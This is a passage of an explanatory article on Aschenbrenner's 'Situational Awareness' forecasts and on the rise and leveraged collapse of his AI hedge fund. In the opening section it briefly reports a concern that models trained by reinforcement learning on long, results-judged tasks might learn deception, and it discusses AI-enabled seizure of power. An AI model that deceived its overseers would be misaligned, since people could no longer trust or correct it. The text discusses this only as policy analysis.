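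Mowshowitz noticed that one of these safeguards conflicts with the forecast. Aschenbrenner wanted developers to delay for as long as possible using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on long tasks judged only by results, since a model might learn that deception works. Yet he expected reinforcement learning to get companies past the shortage of data. Short exercises with checkable answers might be safe enough, but it is hard to see how they alone would produce an AI remote worker that can run a project for weeks.

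Mowshowitz also argued that a pause near the end helps only if alignment is moderately difficult, because the extra months would be unnecessary if it is easy and too few if it is very hard. In *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, Rob Bensinger wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and objected that Aschenbrenner's plan gives up on the scenarios where it fails. In *The Leopold Model*, Mowshowitz called the difficulty of alignment a crux for both men and wrote that he would change many of his conclusions if he shared Aschenbrenner's optimism.

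### A race or a deal?

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the race to build AGI is a "suicide race", not an arms race that leaves the winner better off than the loser. He expected both sides to lose as soon as either one finished, because AGI would arrive before anyone knew how to control it. He was mainly criticizing Dario Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, but he counted Aschenbrenner among the supporters of that strategy.

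Tegmark wanted countries to keep developing "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and to hold back AGI until its makers could provide numerical safety guarantees, as the makers of jet engines do. He argued that the US and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they had for drugs and aircraft. His argument holds if both governments share his view of the danger, but a government that thinks it can probably control AGI, and fears that its rival will build it first, may judge its interests differently.

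Aschenbrenner thought an AI treaty was fanciful, at least early on. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead on superintelligence is decisive, a country could win by cheating with a secret crash programme. Mowshowitz replied that data centres are large physical structures that inspectors might be able to monitor, and that anyone who believed the stakes were this high should try very hard to get an agreement.

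Instead of a treaty between equals, Aschenbrenner proposed three kinds of offer:

- **Close allies** would help build superintelligence, as Britain and the US pooled their work on the atomic bomb in the Quebec Agreement of 1943. He had in mind Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries.
- **Other countries, including some dictatorships,** would share the peaceful benefits and receive a promise that the coalition wouldn't use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.
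- **China and other adversaries** would get a similar offer, with a guarantee of non-interference in their affairs, once the US had plainly won.

Mowshowitz doubted that China would accept, because the deal would humiliate China and require it to trust the US. He still thought the US should make the offer if it ever reached that position.

*Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) raises a different objection, that describing a coming race makes one more likely. Officials who hear that China is certain to race have a reason to start first. Aschenbrenner can reply that ignoring a race won't prevent it, but besides describing a race, he urged the government to begin early.

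### Locking down the labs

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner treated the theft of model weights and the theft of algorithms as separate problems. Stolen weights would matter most once a model could automate AI research, because China could then start its own intelligence explosion. The algorithms needed protection immediately, since companies were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Thousands of people had access to important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and researchers talked about their work at parties. Google DeepMind had rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 3 would stop North Korea and level 4 would give a company a chance against the most capable states.

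He thought companies could quickly match the secrecy of quantitative trading firms, whose employees could give away a valuable strategy in an hour's conversation. Defending against a full Chinese effort would take much more:

- data centres with no outside connection, guarded like secure military bases, including those that only run finished models;
- new hardware encryption and close checks on every supplier;
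- researchers working in rooms built for classified information, with security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave;
- approval from several people before anyone could run code;
- regular attempts by the National Security Agency or a similar body to break in.

Companies cannot vet employees this intensively or threaten them with prison for leaks. A security expert told him that even if companies ran a crash security programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made stealing them its top priority.

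Aschenbrenner argued that a company acting alone would lose ground if security slowed it by 10%, but that the country would be better off if every company accepted the delay, because progress at 90% of full speed is worth more than full-speed progress that China also gets. He said less about how security would affect safety research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow that research too, although the lead he wanted to protect was supposed to make time for it.

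Aschenbrenner pointed to two cases from shortly before the essays came out. Russian hackers had stolen emails from Microsoft's executives, which he took as a sign that companies need the government's help against other states. US prosecutors had also charged a Chinese national with stealing AI code from Google. According to the indictment, the man copied the code into Apple's Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

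The Google case supports his argument more strongly, because he thought Google probably had the best security of any AI company, and the alleged thief needed only everyday software. But model weights are stored in a huge file, which a thief might find much harder to copy unnoticed than emails or code. Some people in the industry are working towards the standard he wanted. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said about 40 people were trying to make the highest security level available to American companies within three years.

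### Who would control The Project?

Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, rather than an outright seizure of the companies. The government would work with them much as the Pentagon works with Lockheed Martin. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected an alarming demonstration of AI's abilities, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the companies, to persuade Washington. Civilian uses would follow, as they did when Boeing used technology from its military bombers in the 707 airliner.

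Aschenbrenner's precedent for a sudden change of mind in government was March 2020, when the US shut down within weeks of dismissing Covid. Mowshowitz drew the opposite lesson, because the government had acted only after it was too late to contain the virus. He thought that if it responded as slowly to superintelligence, it might find it was no longer in charge.

Patel raised the main objection to the recommendation, asking why the most important technology should be handed to a top-down government if the reason to beat China is to avoid a top-down authoritarian system. He preferred several private companies selling AI widely, with government help on security. He argued that a president could use superintelligence to seize power just as a chief executive could, and that a government that took control of AI would find it hard to give up.

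Aschenbrenner replied that only two or three companies would be able to afford the largest clusters. If one of them gained a six-month lead, the public would be trusting its chief executive to be a benevolent dictator. He said Americans keep nuclear weapons in check through laws, courts and elected government, not by giving every company its own arsenal. Those institutions had lasted more than 200 years, he argued, while OpenAI's special governance structure had failed its first test. He wanted the Senate to confirm The Project's leaders. He also wanted the AI systems to follow the Constitution, as generals do when they refuse unlawful orders.

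This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to one company, but it doesn't show that the old safeguards would work on a government that has it. A would-be dictator today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Aschenbrenner warned that a perfectly obedient robot army would free China's rulers from the fear of coups and rebellions. An American president with such an army would have the same freedom unless someone else could control which orders it obeyed. Mowshowitz asked whether Congress and the courts would hold any keys to the system. Patel asked why people inside The Project, with technology decades ahead, would still need to trade with everyone else. Aschenbrenner answered that he didn't know, and that it would be "rough".

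### What governments have done

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and high priority for their supplies. The goal and the partnership with industry closely match those of The Project, but the commission didn't ask the companies to merge or put them under one chain of command. Congress has not created the programme. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner's essays with bringing the idea of such a project into the mainstream, but that doesn't show that the commission got its proposal from him.

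Stargate, the data centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025, resembles The Project mainly in size. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compared Stargate's planned investment of about $100 billion a year with the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which each cost 0.4% of US economic output at their peaks, and called it a step in that direction. But private investors pay for Stargate, and private companies own the results.

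President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. He directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and federal scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. Companies take part, but the mission is meant to speed up science and does not give the government control over their most advanced models.

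Officials also gained some access to AI models in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and gave officials no control over the models' training or security.

Under his timetable, the government has until 2028 to take over, but as of December 2026 the leading companies are still private competitors. Congress is debating regulation, which he thought was too slow for an intelligence explosion. Under The Project, officials would themselves decide whether to begin the next training run.

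## How did the fund grow so fast, and why did it nearly collapse?

Aschenbrenner's forecast was also an investment idea. He wrote in 2024 that only a few hundred people in AI knew what was coming. If he was right, share prices did not yet reflect how much the AI companies would have to buy. In the Patel interview that June, he discussed his plans for an investment firm and said that "not blowing up is task number one and two". An investor who is right about AI's progress by 2027 can still lose everything in 2026 if prices fall far enough and lenders want their money back.

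His first backers were Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, along with Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, and the investor Daniel Gross. They reportedly put in $225 million, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, a CNBC report by Son (2026). Aschenbrenner had never managed money before. He recruited other young technology enthusiasts, including friends from Columbia, and in June 2026 the firm still disclosed only eight employees. Its main fund took its first investment on 1 November 2024 and had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors by March 2026.

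### What the fund bought

The fund bought shares in companies that supply what AI developers need. These included memory chip makers, such as Micron, Sandisk and SK Hynix, and data centre companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius. The fund also bet on electricity, as Goldman (2026) described in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*. That bet included Bitcoin miners, because they already have sites with large grid connections, which a new data centre can wait years to get.

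The fund paired these holdings with short positions in software companies, including Salesforce, Intuit and Adobe. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Aschenbrenner expected AI models to replace much of what these companies sell. If their shares rose instead, the fund would have to buy them back for more than it had sold them for.

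The fund also bought stakes in private companies. Just before the sale to Citadel, these made up about a third of its holdings, and the largest, in Anthropic, was worth about $5 billion. Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, which creates a possible conflict of interest.

Hedge funds often protect themselves by combining purchases with short sales, which make money when the whole market falls. In this fund, both depended on investors' confidence in AI. If investors lost that confidence, they would sell shares in the data centre companies and return to the software companies they had given up on, and the fund would lose money on both its purchases and its short sales.

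The fund made money on both for more than a year. Varun lists gains of 67%, 33% and 56% for the last three quarters of 2025, followed by 439% in 2026 before the crash. Those returns would have turned $100 invested at the start of April 2025 into about $1,870 by the end of June 2026.

### What a 13F shows

Aschenbrenner's admirers tried to copy him by reading the fund's 13F reports. A large US investment manager must file one within 45 days of the end of each quarter, listing the US-traded shares and options it held on the quarter's last day. The reports exclude short sales, private stakes and borrowing. Anyone copying the fund therefore saw only part of its portfolio, up to 45 days late.

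Options make the totals in a 13F easy to misread. A put option is the right to sell a share at a set price, so it gains value when the share falls. A call option is the right to buy at a set price. The manager lists an option at the value of the shares it covers, not at what the option cost. A put on 1,000 shares trading at $100 appears as $100,000, even if the fund paid $5,000 for it.

The fund reported $13.7 billion for 31 March 2026, but about $8.5 billion of that was the value of shares underlying put options, including large bets against chipmakers. The fund didn't own those shares and could lose only what it had paid for the options. The total also left out the Anthropic stake, so it was neither the money under management nor the money at risk. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's 'Situational Awareness' Files 13F Quarterly Investment Disclosure* (Inabinet, 2026) treated it as the size of the fund.

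A 13F also omits an option's strike price and expiry date, which would show how much protection it offers. Chip stocks had their worst month since 2002 in July, so puts on chipmakers should have made large profits. The fund's losses suggest that it had few puts left by then, or that they covered only a small part of its holdings.

### How borrowing multiplies a loss

Reports of the fund's leverage vary. Son put it at up to 400%. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund was leveraged three to four times and that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. These descriptions imply different amounts of debt. With fourfold leverage, a fund with $100 of its own borrows $300 and holds $400 of stock. If it borrows four dollars for every dollar of its own, it holds $500.

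Suppose a fund starts with $100 of its own and fourfold leverage, and its lenders insist that it never exceed that ratio:

| | Stock held | Loan | Fund's own capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $400 | $300 | $100 |
| Prices fall 15% | $340 | $300 | $40 |
| The fund sells $180 of stock to repay debt | $160 | $120 | $40 |
| Prices fall another 15% | $136 | $120 | $16 |

The first fall costs the fund $60, and its stock is now worth 8.5 times its capital. Its lenders make a margin call, a demand that it put up more collateral or reduce its debt. To get back to fourfold leverage, the fund has to sell more than half of its remaining stock while prices are low. After the second fall it has lost 84% of its money, while an investor who hadn't borrowed would have lost about 28%. If the fund had refused to sell, it would now owe more than its stock was worth.

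Aschenbrenner's fund can't have kept fourfold leverage on all its capital through July. At that leverage, a 25% fall in its investments would have wiped it out, and its four largest holdings from the March filing fell by more than 35%. Its private stakes probably helped it survive, since they made up a large part of the portfolio and did not fall with the stock market from day to day.

### The last week of July

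Some banks had offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished as *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. The fund's main lenders were Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. But Barclays turned the fund away because its bets were so concentrated in one sector, and the investment bank Jefferies declined because of concerns about the fund's hedging.

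In July, traders began to worry that spending on AI infrastructure was not producing clear returns. Memory and data centre stocks fell sharply. Software stocks rose, so the short sales also lost money (Faber, 2026, *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, CNBC). The banks made margin calls, and the fund sold stock to meet them. Its sales pushed prices down further, which led to more margin calls.

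Aschenbrenner looked for cash elsewhere. He approached the investment firms Sequoia and Greenoaks about buying some of the private stakes, including $3.5 billion of the Anthropic shares, but the deal fell through. The trading firms Millennium and Jane Street considered buying the public portfolio. Jane Street was also an investor in the fund. Citadel heard about the fund's trouble and called him, and he eventually spoke to its founder, Ken Griffin.

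They negotiated through the night and agreed just before the market opened on Thursday 30 July. Citadel bought about $16 billion of stocks at more than 10% below market value, a discount of at least $1.6 billion. Aschenbrenner used the cash to repay the banks and kept the private stakes. That day he wrote to his investors, "We let you down this month." He told them that the short sales and the borrowing were gone, and that he would run the public portfolio without leverage while the firm learned from what had happened.

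Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026) compared the episode to the 2021 collapse of Archegos, an investment firm that had made a few very large bets with borrowed money. The main difference is that Aschenbrenner's investors bore the losses and the banks that lent to him were repaid, whereas Archegos left losses with the lenders that were slower to act.

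### How much did the investors lose?

Sen and Saini of Reuters wrote that the fund's "portfolio value" fell 67% in July, which could mean the value of its stocks alone. But the reported returns suggest that the figure covers the whole fund. A gain of 439% turns $100 into $539, and a 67% loss then leaves $178, a gain of 78% since January. This is close to what Aschenbrenner told investors, that the fund was still up about 80%.

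His later figures also fit. The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter and was up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The fund therefore seems to have earned roughly 5% on its remaining money in August and September.

Despite the fund's gain for the year, anyone who invested on 1 July had $33 left of every $100 at the end of the month. The fund would have to triple to make up that loss. Its published returns give every period equal weight, however much money was in the fund at the time, so they can't show how many investors made money.

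The dollar figures are harder to reconcile. Son and Bloomberg both reported that assets fell from $45 billion in early July to about $10 billion. Faber described it as a $24 billion fund on 30 July, which might have been its size partway through the fall. But the Financial Times reported in November that the fund had managed "more than $20bn" before the crisis, which would normally suggest a figure well below $45 billion.

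A fund that loses 67% and has $10 billion left must have started with about $30 billion, if nobody added or withdrew money. The fund had raised $1.76 billion by March. Even if investors had put in all of it by April 2025, the reported returns would have turned it into about $33 billion by the end of June 2026. The $45 billion may therefore include later investments, or assets that the fund had bought with borrowed money. *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026) put July's loss at $30 billion, and Varun put it at about $35 billion. But if the fund started the month with $30 billion of its own, it lost about $20 billion.

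### Short sellers or too much debt?

Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors that he took full responsibility, but he also blamed short sellers who had targeted the shares he owned. He compared the collapse to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability".

The Wall Street Journal's *צדו אותו* ("They hunted him", 2026) reports that traders heard rumours that the fund was selling its Anthropic stake and noticed unusual activity in the options market. Some avoided the fall and others profited from it. The 13F reports would have helped them guess what the fund owned.

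Still, short sellers could count on the fund having to sell only because it had borrowed so much. If it had owned the same shares outright, it could have waited instead of being forced to sell. The sale came right before the market recovered, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. Jerry Diao, who runs a Wall Street coaching firm, told Son that many people had expected the fund to collapse sooner or later, but said Aschenbrenner might be right about AI in the long run.

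Other critics concentrated on the size of the bets. The Free Press quoted one who joked that "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, gives the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest over the long run. For an investor who can borrow, it is roughly

$$\text{best leverage} = \frac{\text{expected yearly return above the cost of borrowing}}{\text{variance of yearly returns}}$$

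Kelly's formula calls for smaller bets as risk rises, so The Free Press isn't quite fair in describing full Kelly as seeking the highest return without regard for loss. But the formula depends on an expected return that nobody knows. Suppose a group of AI stocks has a yearly volatility of 50%, which makes the variance 0.25. Fourfold leverage is then right only for someone who expects the stocks to beat the cost of borrowing by 100% a year. If the true figure is 50%, the best leverage is twofold, and an investor with fourfold leverage would do no better in the long run than by holding cash.

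A believer in the essays might well have expected returns of 100% a year, and until July the fund had earned far more. Good results also make it hard to tell whether an investor judged the odds correctly or just took a lot of risk in a rising market. Aschenbrenner later blamed "an arrogant West Coast attitude" towards Wall Street's doubts about AI and said "the market humbled us", in remarks quoted by Varun.

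### After the sale

In August the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, subpoenaed major banks for information about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, noted that such an inquiry can end without any action and doesn't mean that the fund is the target. The firm replied that it would cooperate and that regulators could be expected to look closely at a fund with such large gains and losses.

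Aschenbrenner was soon buying again. On 6 August, *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a new $400 million bet. By 30 September the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian cloud company, according to *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, Hedgeweek's summary of a CNBC report. It also had smaller stakes in bitcoin miners, and call options on Nebius, Sandisk and Bloom Energy, which supplies power to data centres.

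AI stocks then fell again. In October, SharonAI lost 58% and the miner IREN lost 41%. The filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned them. If it had kept all its SharonAI shares, it would have lost about $255 million on them that month, or about 2.5% of a $10 billion fund. That loss could not have set off another round of margin calls if the fund had no debt.

In early November a false rumour spread that the fund had failed for good. Mark (2026) repeated it, based on a post on X, in *Leopold Aschenbrenners Fund (Situational Awareness) has reportedly officially blown up…*. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the fund managed more than $10 billion and that Aschenbrenner was talking to banks and investors about a relaunch, informally called "Situational Awareness 2.0".

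Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which summarises that report, says that he might raise outside money in 2027 and borrow again, but had not decided on either. JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending, but he was talking to other banks, including Jefferies. The firm had grown to about 30 employees and was looking for a chief risk officer.

In his letter of 24 November, Aschenbrenner confirmed that the fund was closed to new money for now. He expected to sell short again one day and possibly to borrow, at lower levels than before. "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," he wrote, according to Dina. He favoured Anthropic and robotics, and expected Nvidia, gold and property to lose value. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treated the letter as a summary of how far Silicon Valley and Wall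 Street disagree.

The fund is still concentrated. If the $5 billion estimate is right, Anthropic makes up about half of it. After Anthropic's initial public offering, Aschenbrenner counted about 70% of the portfolio as public equities. A few days earlier, the Financial Times had described it as mostly private. He told investors he might reduce the Anthropic stake, although he remained very positive about the company at its offering price.
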